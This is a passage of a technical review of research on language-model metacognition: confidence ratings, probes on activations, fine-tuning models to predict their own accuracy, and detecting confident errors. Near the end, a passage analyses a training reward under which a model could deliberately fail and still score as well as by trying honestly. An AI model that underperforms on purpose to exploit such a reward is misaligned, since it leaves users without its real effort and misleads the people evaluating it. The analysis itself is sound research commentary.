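The ratios are also doubtful. Cacioli objected that, without a two-way choice, the M-ratio is near 1 whatever the model does, and the token figures are near 1. The figures for stated confidence come from *Beyond 0–100* (Dai and Wang, 2026), which calculates d′ from how often right and wrong answers receive a confidence rating above a cut-off. It calculates meta-d′ from the same ratings with other cut-offs, so its ratio may have the same defect.

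Better evidence comes from two-choice tasks, where the M-ratio is properly defined. Servajean and Servajean reported M-ratios of roughly 0.65 to 0.90 on these tasks, which imply that confidence ratings lost 10 to 35 per cent of the sensitivity available for the decision. *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models* (Steyvers, Belem and Smyth, 2025) cites earlier research showing that models maintain internal uncertainty signals, but that their expressed confidence is poor at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The worst result is in *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026), where the stated confidence of ten models was almost unrelated to their accuracy before fine-tuning. Stated confidence in models not trained to report it therefore ranges from moderately good to nearly worthless, and a result for one model and prompt is a poor guide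 to another.

### How the scale changes the rating

Some of the loss happens when the model turns its uncertainty into a number. Dai and Wang asked six models to answer questions and rate their confidence from 0 (none) to 100 (absolute certainty). Each model's three most common values made up 78.2 to 92.1 per cent of its ratings, and no model used more than 28 of the 101 possible values. The most common rating was 95 for GPT-5.2, 90 for both Llama 4 models and 100 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

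Dai and Wang then changed the scale to see whether the ratings would adapt. With a scale from 60 to 100, a model should give 60 when it has no confidence and spread the rest of its ratings over the new range. Instead, the ratings bunched near the top, and the middle 90 per cent of Qwen3-30B's ratings covered only 3.1 per cent of the range. On a scale from 3 to 38, up to 21.2 per cent of a model's ratings fell well outside the permitted range, and at least 58 per cent of every model's ratings were still multiples of five. We would expect this if the choice of number depends partly on which numbers are common in training text.

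A confidence scale from 0 to 20 worked better than one from 0 to 100 for all six models, and for a seventh that Dai and Wang added as a check. GPT-5.2's meta-d′ rose from 1.84 to 1.92 and Qwen3-30B's from 1.22 to 1.34. A scale from 0 to 5 gave the lowest meta-d′ for every model. The 0 to 20 scale still worked better when Dai and Wang varied the temperature and the prompt wording in smaller tests.

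The number of options doesn't fully explain the difference between scales. The scale from 0 to 20 has 21 whole numbers, but about nine in ten ratings on the scale from 0 to 100 were already multiples of five, of which there are also 21. Perhaps the models have weaker habits about numbers like 17 and 18 than about 90 and 95. The cut-off for a high rating may also contribute. Dai and Wang count a rating as high if it is above 90 or 95 per cent of the scale, so on the shortest scale only a 5 counts.

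Some of the paper's figures are also hard to reconcile. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a rating of 100 on 68.4 per cent of questions and was right on 79 per cent of those, compared with 78 per cent overall, so its top rating carried almost no information. With these numbers, its AUROC could be at most about 0.57, but the paper reports 0.79. Averaging over three sets of questions might explain some of this gap, but probably not all of it. The finding that ratings bunch on round numbers is based on a simple count and doesn't have this problem, so it is firmer than the finding that a 0 to 20 scale helps.

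### Confidence in single steps of a calculation

A confidence score for a whole answer doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Have Intrinsic Meta-Cognition, but Need a Good Lens*, tested whether a model's internal state can identify the faulty steps. Three models solved mathematics problems in separate steps, and the researchers calculated six measures for each step without training a probe. Four used token probabilities: the highest probability at each position, perplexity (how surprising the text is under the model's own probabilities), entropy (how widely the model spreads its probability over possible tokens) and change in entropy. The other two tracked how the activations changed from layer to layer.

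A separate model trained to judge mathematical reasoning labelled the steps as right or wrong. Ma and colleagues then calculated how well each measure separated them. These are the AUROC values for entropy and for one of the layer-change measures, on problems from grade school (GSM8K), competitions (MATH500) and undergraduate or olympiad level (MinervaMATH):

| Model and measure | GSM8K | MATH500 | MinervaMATH |
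|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, entropy | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, layer changes | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, entropy | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, layer changes | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, entropy | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, layer changes | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

The signal is real but weak. It mostly fades on harder problems, where a warning would be most useful. The best measure also varies by model. On grade-school problems, layer changes work better than entropy for Qwen and Llama, but are almost useless for Mistral.

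Ma and colleagues tried to improve the measures by letting later steps affect the scores of earlier ones. If $s_i$ is the original score of step $i$, the adjusted score starts from

$$Q_i = s_i + \gamma\,Q_{i+1},$$

where $\gamma$ sets how much the later steps count. They then rescale the values so that the scores within each solution sum to one. The idea is that a mistake may show up as uncertainty further on. This raised the AUROC in 68.5 per cent of the 54 combinations of model, problem set and measure. For Qwen's entropy on the hardest problems it went from 0.53 to 0.65, but for Llama's entropy on the easiest ones it fell from 0.67 to 0.61. The adjustment also makes a score depend on the step's position and on the length of the solution. If late steps and long solutions contain more errors, the AUROC could rise without any better reading of the model's uncertainty.

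A more practical test was to sample six solutions and pick the one with the highest confidence. On grade-school problems, Qwen's accuracy was at most 60.0 per cent with this method, or 75.6 per cent with the adjustment, compared with 86.8 per cent when taking the most common answer. Agreement among samples was a much better guide than internal confidence in any one of them. On the hardest problems, choosing Llama's solutions by entropy was more accurate than taking the most common answer, by 8.8 to 7.0 per cent, but the difference was only five problems out of 272.

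The labels are also a weakness because another model, rather than people, produced them. To check them, Ma and colleagues compared how the six measures ranked under these labels with how they ranked in the sampling test. The two rankings agreed on the best measure in only one of nine cases, but in six of the nine, the top measure under the labels was among the sampling test's top three.

### When ability falls and confidence does not

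*The Source of Competence Shapes Metacognition in Language Models* reports that models with similar accuracy often differed greatly in calibration, depending on where their ability came from. The paper compares several ways of limiting a model: using a smaller one, degrading part of its memory, cutting its reasoning short, or storing its weights at lower precision. It also covers models that answer from evidence supplied with the question. In some narrow ranges of damage, models lost much of their ability but remained highly confident.

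Partial or outdated memory caused much more overconfidence than complete ignorance did. This is consistent with how token probabilities arise. A model with no information, as in the birthday example, has low confidence in any one answer. But a model that learned the name of a country's president from text written before a new one was elected still strongly associates the question with the old name, so it gives the wrong name a high probability. Partial damage might have a similar effect if it removes the details of a fact but leaves enough to produce a specific answer. The study's own explanation is that the reliability of confidence depends on how accessible and stable the stored knowledge is.

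This matters when a developer compresses a model or leaves it in use after the facts have changed. A confidence threshold that worked for the original model may let through many more errors, and measuring accuracy alone would not show how confident the model is when it is wrong. Since the overconfident ranges are narrow, testing only an intact model and a badly damaged one could also miss them.

### Larger and newer models

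Most of the evidence from token probabilities and activations comes from open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Tests of larger commercial models usually rely on what the model states or chooses. Developers rarely disclose whether they trained these models to report confidence well, so a strong result might come from that training.

In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whether they could solve problems from six question sets. The models answered yes or no. On factual questions, they largely agreed about which questions were hard, and differed mainly in how hard a question had to be before they answered no.

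A shared sense of difficulty is useful, but it isn't specific to the model. To test whether confidence also reflects a model's own abilities, Moran and Whiting compared the models in pairs. Suppose model A answers yes and model B answers no on one group of questions, and the reverse on another group. If confidence does reflect ability, A should do better than B on the first group and worse on the second. This relationship was barely stronger than chance, and it disappeared once Moran and Whiting allowed for differences in overall performance. A model's judgments predicted another model's results about as well as they predicted its own.

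Mathematics seemed to be an exception, but only when a reasoning model was paired with one that doesn't reason at length. The reasoning models worked through the problem before they answered yes or no, so their answers don't show that they already had information about whether they could solve it.

These results are narrower than the paper's title suggests. Yes-or-no questions don't capture degrees of confidence. Most of them also came before the model had tried to answer, whereas the probability a model assigns to a finished answer reflects what happened during the attempt. And if models trained on similar text have similar strengths, a shared estimate of difficulty could be fairly accurate for each of them. But Moran and Whiting found that the shared estimate matched performance mainly on questions that nearly all models got right or nearly all got wrong.

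Frontier models also performed unevenly on Cacioli's battery of tests, in which models keep or withdraw their answers. Claude Sonnet 4.6 withdrew wrong answers more often than right ones by the largest average margin, but that margin ranged from 8 percentage points on learning tasks to 93 on number comparisons. On six deliberately misleading questions, 17 of the 20 models got every answer wrong, kept them all and bet that they were right. Gemini 3.1 Pro kept 97 per cent of its answers and withdrew right ones slightly more often than wrong ones. That fits the finding that its ratings of 100 carry little information, and makes the AUROC of 0.79 look even less plausible.

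Larger models were not consistently better at this. On the battery's calibration task, the gap grew with model size from 17 to 28 points in the GPT-5.4 family but shrank from 30 to 11 in the Qwen family. Cacioli describes the rankings for accuracy and self-monitoring as largely inverted, but accuracy and the average gap were barely correlated (0.16). Each model took the test only once.

Doing a task may not help language models much in judging how well they did it. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people and four language models estimated how well they would do at trivia, predictions and a picture-guessing game. Both groups were overconfident beforehand, but only the people appeared able to adjust their estimates afterwards in light of how they had done.

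Moran and Whiting found that the text models wrote contained useful information that their stated judgments left out. They fitted a simple classifier to surface features of the text a model wrote while deciding whether it could solve a problem. On three of the six sets of questions, the classifier predicted success better than the model's own yes or no. Like a probe, the classifier had the advantage of being trained on marked answers.

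## Ten models trained to predict their own accuracy

Training a model on its own answers, marked for correctness, can improve its confidence estimates. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer did this with ten open models whose stated confidence had been almost unrelated to their accuracy. The estimates became much better, and confidence matched accuracy on questions close to the training data. On less familiar questions, though, it mostly measured how strongly the model favoured one answer, whether or not that answer was right.

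### How the training worked

The ten models came from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, and most had 3 to 9 billion parameters. They answered multiple-choice questions without writing out any reasoning. Yax and colleagues used MMLU-Pro, which covers academic subjects from law to physics, MedMCQA, which covers medicine, and arithmetic problems they generated themselves. MMLU-Pro and the arithmetic problems each had a four-option and a ten-option version, making five question sets.

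The test questions came from topics held out of training. The held-out topics were computer science, history and philosophy for MMLU-Pro, and ophthalmology, physiology and skin for the medical set. For arithmetic, the training set had additions, subtractions and harder multiplications, and the test set had multiplications by a one-digit number. The splits were chosen so that the models were about equally accurate on the training and test questions.

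They measured two things on each question, both from the probabilities that the original model gave to the options. Accuracy is the probability of the correct option. Output consistency is

$$1 - \frac{H}{\log M}$$

where $H$ is the entropy of the probabilities and $M$ is the number of options. It is 0 when the model spreads its probability evenly and 1 when it puts everything on one option.

Before each model answered, Yax and colleagues showed it the question and its options and asked how likely it was to get the question right. Untrained models replied with a percentage. For the trained versions, they added LoRA matrices and a linear probe at the last layer, then trained both to minimise a proper scoring rule, the squared error between the probe's output and the model's accuracy.

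The model could not answer questions with the LoRA matrices applied, so the original model answers them and an adapted copy predicts how well the original will do.

### Two signals in the trained confidence

On the held-out topics, the average correlation between confidence and accuracy rose from 0.04 to 0.73. It improved for every model on every set. Yax and colleagues then checked whether the trained confidence was closer to accuracy or to output consistency. These are the correlations for Qwen3.5-9B on the four-option sets, including those from a second experiment with the probe halfway through the network:

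| Test questions and probe | Correlation with accuracy | Correlation with consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, last layer | 0.81 | 0.94 |
| Arithmetic, last layer | 0.99 | 0.84 |
| Medicine, middle layer | 0.76 | 0.88 |
| Arithmetic, middle layer | 0.86 | 0.88 |

With the probe at the last layer, confidence on the medical questions rose almost linearly with consistency. Many questions that the model nearly always got wrong received high confidence, because it nearly always gave the same wrong answer. On arithmetic, confidence followed accuracy instead. Among the sums that the model answered consistently, confidence was mostly high when the answer was right and low when it was wrong.

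The other models showed the same pattern. On MMLU-Pro and the medical questions, the correlation with accuracy averaged 0.12 lower than the correlation with consistency, but on arithmetic it was 0.27 higher.

Yax and colleagues ran every trained model on all five test sets to see whether the difference arises because models judge themselves better on arithmetic than on facts. Models trained on arithmetic followed accuracy on arithmetic but consistency on medicine and MMLU-Pro. Models trained on medicine or MMLU-Pro followed consistency on every test set, including arithmetic. So the subject alone doesn't explain the difference. The training questions also have to be close to the test questions, as they are when a model trains on most kinds of arithmetic and is tested on another.

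They also used a separate model to turn each question into a vector, then measured the average distance from each test question to the 100 nearest training questions. Across 38,581 test questions, confidence was closer to accuracy when this distance was small and closer to consistency when it was large, with a correlation of 0.49. Distance may not be the only cause, because the arithmetic questions are also far more uniform than the others.

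On medicine and MMLU-Pro, the correlation between confidence and consistency peaked early in training and then stayed level. With more training, confidence on the training questions came to match accuracy almost perfectly, but on the held-out topics it continued to follow consistency. The models had apparently memorised how well they did on particular questions. On arithmetic, confidence began to follow accuracy more closely than consistency almost immediately, on both the training and the test questions.

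The last layer directly determines the token probabilities, so a probe there might copy consistency from the output. To check this, Yax and colleagues retrained every model with the probe halfway through the network, keeping the number of trained weights the same. The average correlation with accuracy was lower, at 0.55, but confidence on medicine and MMLU-Pro still followed consistency, so consistency is already available by the middle of the network. On arithmetic, confidence had followed accuracy more closely than consistency, but this difference shrank from 0.27 to 0.02.

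### What the arithmetic models learned

Yax and colleagues call consistency tracking "first-person" metacognition, because the model reads a property of its own state. They compare accuracy tracking to a third person's view. An observer who had seen a model's graded answers could learn which topics it does well on without access to its internal state.

The comparison doesn't fully explain the arithmetic result. All the arithmetic test questions belong to one category, so an estimate based only on the category would be the same for every question and couldn't correlate with accuracy. A correlation of 0.99 requires the adapted copy to tell one multiplication from another. It may have learned finer patterns in the original's mistakes, such as which numbers tend to lead to errors. Or training on 108,000 marked arithmetic questions may have taught the copy to recognise the correct product even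 when the original gets it wrong. That would also fit the weaker result at the middle layer, where the copy has had only half the network to calculate with. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and under the second the copy would be better at arithmetic rather than at self-monitoring.

### A wrong answer given 95 per cent of the time

Suppose a model gives one option a probability of 0.95 and splits the remaining 0.05 equally among the other three. The entropy is about 0.25, the logarithm of 4 is about 1.39, and the output consistency is 0.82. None of these numbers depends on which option is correct.

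Suppose also that the most probable option is right on 80 per cent of questions where the model's probabilities look like this. A confidence score based only on consistency must be the same for all these questions. The score that minimises squared error is the average accuracy across them, which is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.017, or about 0.76.

| | Favourite option is right | Favourite option is wrong |
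|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.95 | 0.017 |
| Output consistency | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Best confidence from consistency alone | 0.76 | 0.76 |

A developer who sent every answer with confidence below 0.5 to a human reviewer would miss all the wrong answers in this group. Taking more samples would not help much, because ten samples would all give the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, and in most other cases only one or two would differ.

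The example also explains why trained confidence in the medical results never fell below 25 per cent, even though accuracy was often close to zero. If a model spreads its probability evenly over four options, its accuracy is 25 per cent. As its probabilities become more concentrated, its average accuracy usually rises. So 25 per cent is the lowest estimate a model can justify from consistency alone, and to go lower it needs evidence that its favourite option is wrong.

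### Can a model detect its confident errors?

Yax and colleagues suggest that errors of this kind may be undetectable from inside a model. A model learns from text that contains mistakes and can judge truth only by what it has learned, so a false belief may produce the same internal signal as a true one. If so, consistency is the best available guide to correctness.

They add an informal argument about storage. A system with a fixed capacity uses part of it for knowledge and would have to fit a complete description of its limits, including the limits of that description, into the rest. This may rule out perfect self-knowledge, but it doesn't rule out detecting any particular error. A rough summary, such as a list of topics the model often gets wrong, takes very little space.

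In *Confidently Wrong*, Wang (2026) tested whether true and false beliefs produce the same internal signal in three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, and found that they do not. The models answered questions about company accounts with written reasoning, and Wang counted an answer as confident if eight further samples all agreed with it. On the larger of two question sets, 15 to 23 per cent of these confident answers were wrong. Linear probes fitted to the unmodified models' activations separated confident errors from confident correct answers with an AUROC of 0.68 to 0.77, compared with 0.55 to 0.63 for the best single signal from the output.

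Some of this success comes from recognising difficult questions. In a pilot, a probe on an untrained, randomly initialised network still reached about 0.63 over all answers by using surface features of the text. A probe that read the real models' activations before they began to answer had most of the full probe's advantage. When Wang fitted a probe to one set of questions and tested it on the other, the AUROC dropped by 0.07 to 0.16. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) reports a related result for models that reuse the same layers several times. Early in the reasoning, activations added little to predictions across questions once those predictions accounted for question difficulty, but they could still separate two answers to the same question.

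In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied confident errors on trivia and science questions. They counted an error as self-consistent if all 15 samples agreed with the model's wrong answer. In Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made fewer inconsistent errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Confident errors may therefore make up a growing share of errors as models improve.

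In Tan and colleagues' tests of four models, a measure of disagreement among samples had an AUROC of 0.36 to 0.54 on the self-consistent errors, which is around chance or worse. A probe scored higher, at 0.75 to 0.86 on the set it was fitted to and 0.69 to 0.79 on the other set. These figures are not directly comparable with Wang's, because the correct answers did not have to be unanimous in Tan and colleagues' tests.

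Adding activations from a second model that had processed the same answer raised the AUROC on the familiar set to between 0.81 and 0.93. The second model may supply information that the first lacks, because different models often make different confident errors. Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated the same error on only 9.6 per cent of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

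Activations may add much less to what the output already contains when all errors are counted, not just confident ones. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, combined the available output signals into one strong predictor, then added the activations. AUROC rose by only about 0.004 on open-ended questions and 0.039 on multiple choice. An average over all errors could hide a larger gain on the confident ones, so these small gains don't contradict Wang's result.

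The evidence suggests that some confident errors can be detected in a model's activations, but that a model can't identify many of them without outside help. Every probe in these studies needed answers marked right or wrong, and most worked less well on new kinds of questions. If a model learned a falsehood from its training text and nothing in its weights conflicts with it, self-examination won't correct it. But many of the errors that Wang's probes detected were of a different kind, and the probes' advantage was greatest when a model had found the right figures in the accounts but applied the wrong operation or got the sign wrong.

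### Separating the probe from the training

The main weakness of Yax and colleagues' comparison is that they changed two things at once. The 0.04 is for a percentage that the original model wrote in text, while the 0.73 is for a probe on a fine-tuned copy. The improvement could come from the probe, the fine-tuning, or both. They acknowledge the difference and point out that an untrained probe would have produced arbitrary numbers. But they could have trained the probe on the original model's activations without fine-tuning the model.

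Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, had made this comparison on older models, the Llama 2 and Mistral 7B families. They collected about 20,000 graded answers and trained three kinds of confidence estimate. The first was a small neural network that read the last layer of a frozen model. The second added LoRA matrices to the model so that training could also change its activations. The third also used LoRA, but it asked the model whether the proposed answer was correct and took the confidence from the probabilities of the two possible replies.

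The network on the frozen model beat the untrained methods on multiple-choice questions, but good results on open-ended questions required fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with the question in words also transferred better. When Kapoor and colleagues fine-tuned a model this way on multiple-choice questions, it did better on open-ended questions than a frozen-model probe that had been trained on open-ended questions. Training on about 1,000 marked answers worked almost as well as training on 20,000.

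Yax and colleagues used only multiple-choice questions, for which a frozen model's activations worked well in Kapoor and colleagues' study, so some of their improvement is probably due to the probe alone. Kapoor and colleagues' estimates came after the model had answered, while Yax and colleagues' came before. But in *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) fitted linear probes to frozen models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, using activations from before the models had produced any of the answer. Probes fitted to trivia questions also predicted success on other sets of factual questions, and did better than the models' stated confidence.

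The correlations for Qwen3.5-9B also show how much was available without any training. On the medical questions, trained confidence has a correlation of 0.94 with consistency and 0.81 with accuracy. The correlation between consistency and accuracy must then be at least

$$0.94 \times 0.81 - \sqrt{(1 - 0.94^2)(1 - 0.81^2)} \approx 0.56.$$

Anyone who can read the original model's token probabilities can calculate its consistency without marked answers. A fair baseline for this model and these questions is therefore a correlation of at least 0.56. Training raised the correlation from that baseline to at most 0.81, and it also let the copy give its estimate before the original model answers.

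### Does the model know itself better than another model does?

Kapoor and colleagues also tested whether a good confidence estimate depends on self-knowledge. After training, Mistral 7B was better than Llama 2 7B at predicting which of Llama 2 7B's answers were right. In another test, they kept the correct-or-incorrect labels in the training data but replaced the answers with wrong ones, so a model could learn only which questions tended to cause errors. The estimates were about as good as those from the frozen-model probe, but clearly worse than those from normal fine-tuning. Recognising difficult questions therefore explains a good part of the performance, and judging the proposed answer adds more.

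*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) reports that larger models also had no advantage in predicting their own accuracy. Even when neither saw an answer, a Qwen model and a Llama model were about equally good at predicting whether Qwen would be right, and whether Llama would.

These results cast doubt on calling consistency tracking "first-person", but they don't settle the question, because they are about predicting correctness, while Yax and colleagues' trained models often predicted consistency. A model might have special access to how it will spread its probability over the options, even though this doesn't help it predict whether it is right. A simple test would be to train one model to predict another's consistency and compare the results, but Yax and colleagues only trained copies of each model on that model's own accuracy.

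### Training the number itself

In *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-70B to answer a question and output a confidence between 0 and 1. The confidence is a number in the model's text both before and after training, so it is measured the same way each time.

To set the training targets, the researchers sampled ten answers to each question and counted how many matched the most common one. They then replaced this count with the accuracy of the most common answer on questions with the same level of agreement. For example, if eight of the ten samples agreed, but the most common answer was right on only 35 per cent of such questions, the target was 0.35. They also added a little random noise, which made the trained model use a much wider range of numbers but had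 almost no effect on its scores.

These are the results for GPT-4.1-mini after training on three sets of questions together:

| Test questions | AUROC before | AUROC after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (in training) | 0.52 | 0.67 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| Grade-school mathematics (in training) | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.06 |
| Trivia (in training) | 0.75 | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
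| Common misconceptions (new) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Medicine (new) | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.18 |
| Law (new) | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.20 |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the higher AUROC reflects better confidence estimates. The gains on new subjects were real but small, about 0.05 on average, and calibration on the misconceptions got worse. The large drops in calibration error on the familiar subjects partly reflect the choice of questions. Steyvers and colleagues removed many questions on which all ten samples agreed from both the training and test sets, which lowered the model's accuracy and so increased the calibration error from its usual high confidence.

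The targets also limit what the model can learn. Within a set, every question with unanimous samples gets the same target, apart from the noise, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the training doesn't teach the model to separate confident errors from confident correct answers. When Steyvers and colleagues used the level of agreement as the target, without converting it to accuracy, AUROC stayed about the same but calibration error was 0.27 higher. This means the marked answers mainly corrected the scale, and the model's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones came from consistency. Yax and colleagues trained on accuracy question by question, but their models still mostly followed consistency on unfamiliar topics.

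### From rating one answer to comparing two

Steyvers and colleagues also trained the models on a second task, choosing which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. If a model has a single internal estimate of confidence, training it to use that estimate in one task should help with the other.

Training GPT-4.1-mini on one confidence task did not improve its performance on the other. On new subjects, training it to compare questions changed the AUROC of its stated confidence by −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Training it to state a confidence made its comparisons match the consistency of its answers slightly less well. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learned two separate routines. A less drastic explanation is that it has one underlying signal, and fine-tuning on a fixed reply format taught it to express the signal only in that format. They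 examined only the model's text, so their results can't distinguish these explanations. Probing the model's activations during both tasks might distinguish them.

Training on both tasks together raised the AUROC of GPT-4.1-mini's stated confidence on the new subjects by a further 0.03 and lowered the calibration error by 0.04, compared with training on stated confidence alone. Its comparisons also improved. Llama-3.1-70B also gave better confidence ratings after joint training, but its comparisons were worse than after training on comparisons alone. Neither task trained the models on decisions, such as whether to answer a question.

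## Saying "I know" and acting on it

A model's confidence ratings can fail when its decisions don't, and vice versa. Training can improve either one by giving the model new information about its own accuracy, or by connecting information it already has to its words and choices. If training mainly connects existing information, we should find some signal of the model's accuracy inside it before training, and training on one kind of output should improve others.

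Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini to rate single questions and tested it on comparing pairs, and also did the reverse. They found no transfer in either direction. Other researchers have since looked for transfer between ratings and decisions.

### From decisions to ratings

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Latent Metacognitive Capability in Language Models*, a 2026 study of Llama-3.1-8B, uses two tasks. In the Explicit Confidence Task, the model states its confidence about a multiple-choice question. In a separate pass, it answers the question, and the researchers measure how evenly it spreads its probability over the options. The model scores well if its stated confidence is high when its probability is concentrated on one option and low when the probability is spread evenly. In the Delegate Game, the model either answers a question or defers.

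The pretrained model's stated confidence already matched its uncertainty better than chance, and the match improved after instruction tuning and after LoRA fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on the Delegate Game also improved performance on the Explicit Confidence Task. The training labels were only "answer" or "delegate", with no confidence ratings to copy, so the training probably changed something that both the ratings and the delegation decisions depend on.

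Differences between the tasks may explain the apparent conflict between this result and the one for GPT-4.1-mini. Rating a question and deciding whether to answer it each require one estimate, while choosing between two questions requires two estimates and a comparison. In addition, the score in the Explicit Confidence Task measures faithful calibration, not accuracy.

The study also found that, after training, the model's activations at the point where it reports its confidence contained more information about its uncertainty when answering. The direction in the activations associated with high reported confidence also lined up with the direction associated with answers the model was certain of.

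Lining up is only a correlation, so researchers test for a causal link by steering, which means changing the activations while the model runs. They typically find a direction by subtracting a model's average activations in one condition, such as low confidence, from its average in another. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) rescales this vector to the average size of the activations at the chosen layer, then adds a multiple of it:

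$$a' = a + \alpha \hat{v}.$$

Here $a$ is the original activation, $\hat{v}$ is the rescaled vector and $\alpha$ sets the strength. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the push is a tenth as large as a typical activation. If the stated confidence changes with $\alpha$, it depends on that direction or on something the push disturbs.

In Llama-3.1-8B, interventions of this general kind changed the confidence reports but left accuracy mostly intact, so they did not simply damage the model. They could still have worked by making the model more likely to output high or low numbers, without affecting any estimate of uncertainty.

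*Reusable Uncertainty Representations Support Metacognitive Behavior in Llama-3.3-70B* makes that explanation less likely, at least for a larger model. The researchers derived their directions from the model's uncertainty while it answered factual questions, not from its confidence reports. The same directions carried over to other question sets, to stated confidence and to delegation, and steering along them changed how the model delegated. Removing them had a weaker and more selective effect, so the model can also rely on other information.

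Stated confidence can leave out most of the information a model has about whether its answer is right. In seven of the eight models in *Making LLMs Say What They Know*, linear probes separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.88, while the models' average stated confidence was roughly 95 to 99 per cent. The study's remedy is to fine-tune a model with LoRA to state the confidence that a probe estimates from its activations, so the training targets come from information the model already has.

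### Asking for the answer and asking "do you know?"

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026) trained the yes-or-no report directly. They gave a model each trivia question in two separate conversations, asking for the answer in one and whether the model knew it in the other. Because the model doesn't see its own answer when it replies "yes" or "no", it can't just judge how plausible that answer looks.

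They score the replies with type-2 $d'$, which applies the formula for $d'$ to the model's judgments about itself. The hit rate is the share of correctly answered questions that get a "yes", and the false-alarm rate is the share of wrongly answered questions that get one. Using both rates matters most for accurate models, because their replies can match most of their results even if they always reply "yes". Gemini 3 Flash's replies matched its results 90.7 per cent of the time, but always replying "yes" would have matched them 92.7 per cent of the time, since it answered that share of the questions correctly. Its type-2 $d'$ was only 0.68, because it also replied "yes" to about 88 per cent of the questions it got wrong.

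The training reward depends on both replies:

| | Replies "yes" | Replies "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 2 | 1 |
| Answer is wrong | 0 | 1 |

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, "yes" earns $2p$ on average and "no" always earns 1, so the model should reply "yes" when $p$ is above one half. A reward for matching replies alone would have the same loophole as the Brier penalty alone. Under the reward above, replying "no" and failing deliberately earns 1, and an honest attempt earns at least as much on average. But when $p$ is below one half, an attempt earns no more than a deliberate mistake, so the reward doesn't encourage the model to try.

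Park and colleagues maximise this reward with an evolution strategy. Ordinary gradient training uses backpropagation to calculate how a small change in each weight would affect the loss. An evolution strategy tries out random changes to the whole model. In each round, it makes $N$ copies of the model, adds random noise $\epsilon_i$ to the weights of copy $i$, and has every copy answer both kinds of question. It then rescales the rewards so that an average copy scores zero, and updates the weights $\theta$ by

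$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t + \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{F}_i\,\epsilon_i,$$

where $\hat{F}_i$ is the rescaled reward and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. The weights move towards the noise in copies that scored above average and away from the noise in copies that scored below it. This needs many runs of the model but no backpropagation.

An evolution strategy suits this reward because each copy gets one score for its behaviour in both conversations. Standard reinforcement learning can also train for this goal, by giving the outputs of both conversations the same reward and estimating a gradient from that. Park and colleagues argue that backpropagation can't compute gradients across separate runs, but this is true only of differentiating through the sampled answers.

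All five open models improved:

| Model | Type-2 $d'$ before | Type-2 $d'$ after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.20 | 0.93 | 42.9% | 41.9% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.29 | 1.02 | 35.7% | 51.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.94 | 50.4% | 60.7% |
| Gemma3 4B | 0.04 | 0.92 | 46.5% | 55.6% |
| Llama3.2 3B | 0.20 | 0.89 | 53.7% | 55.6% |

The smallest Qwen model is the clearest case, because its accuracy barely changed. Both before and after training, it replied "yes" to about 58 per cent of the questions it got right, but its "yes" rate on the questions it got wrong fell from 50 to 23 per cent. In the other models, accuracy rose too, and type-2 $d'$, unlike the M-ratio, isn't corrected for skill at the task. For the same reason, we can conclude little from Qwen2.5 3B's lead over Claude Sonnet 4.5 (1.02 to 0.95). Claude answered 93 per cent of the questions correctly,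 so the two models were judging very different sets of errors. Qwen had also trained on this type of question.

The final scores are much closer together than the starting scores. Perhaps the models had similar information before training but differed in how much their "yes" answers reflected it. The probabilities they gave to "yes" and "no" partly support this. In the Qwen models, these probabilities separated right from wrong answers better than chance before training, with an AUROC of 0.60 for the 3B model. After training, all three reached about 0.75. But the models could also have learned which kinds of trivia question are hard. A probe on the original models would help distinguish the two explanations, since an AUROC near 0.75 would mean that most of the information was there before training.

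### Does the report carry over to a decision?

Park and colleagues also tested the Qwen models with a single prompt, not used in training, that asked them to answer a question or return "I don't know" if they had no answer. The strictest measure counts only cases where the correctness of the model's original answer, its "yes" or "no", and its choice to answer or abstain all agree. Chance agreement is 25 per cent. After training, the score rose from 28.9 to 59.7 per cent for the 3B model and from 34.9 to 55.5 per cent for the 7B model. Training the models' reports therefore also improved their decisions about whether to answer, the reverse of the transfer in Llama-3.1-8B.

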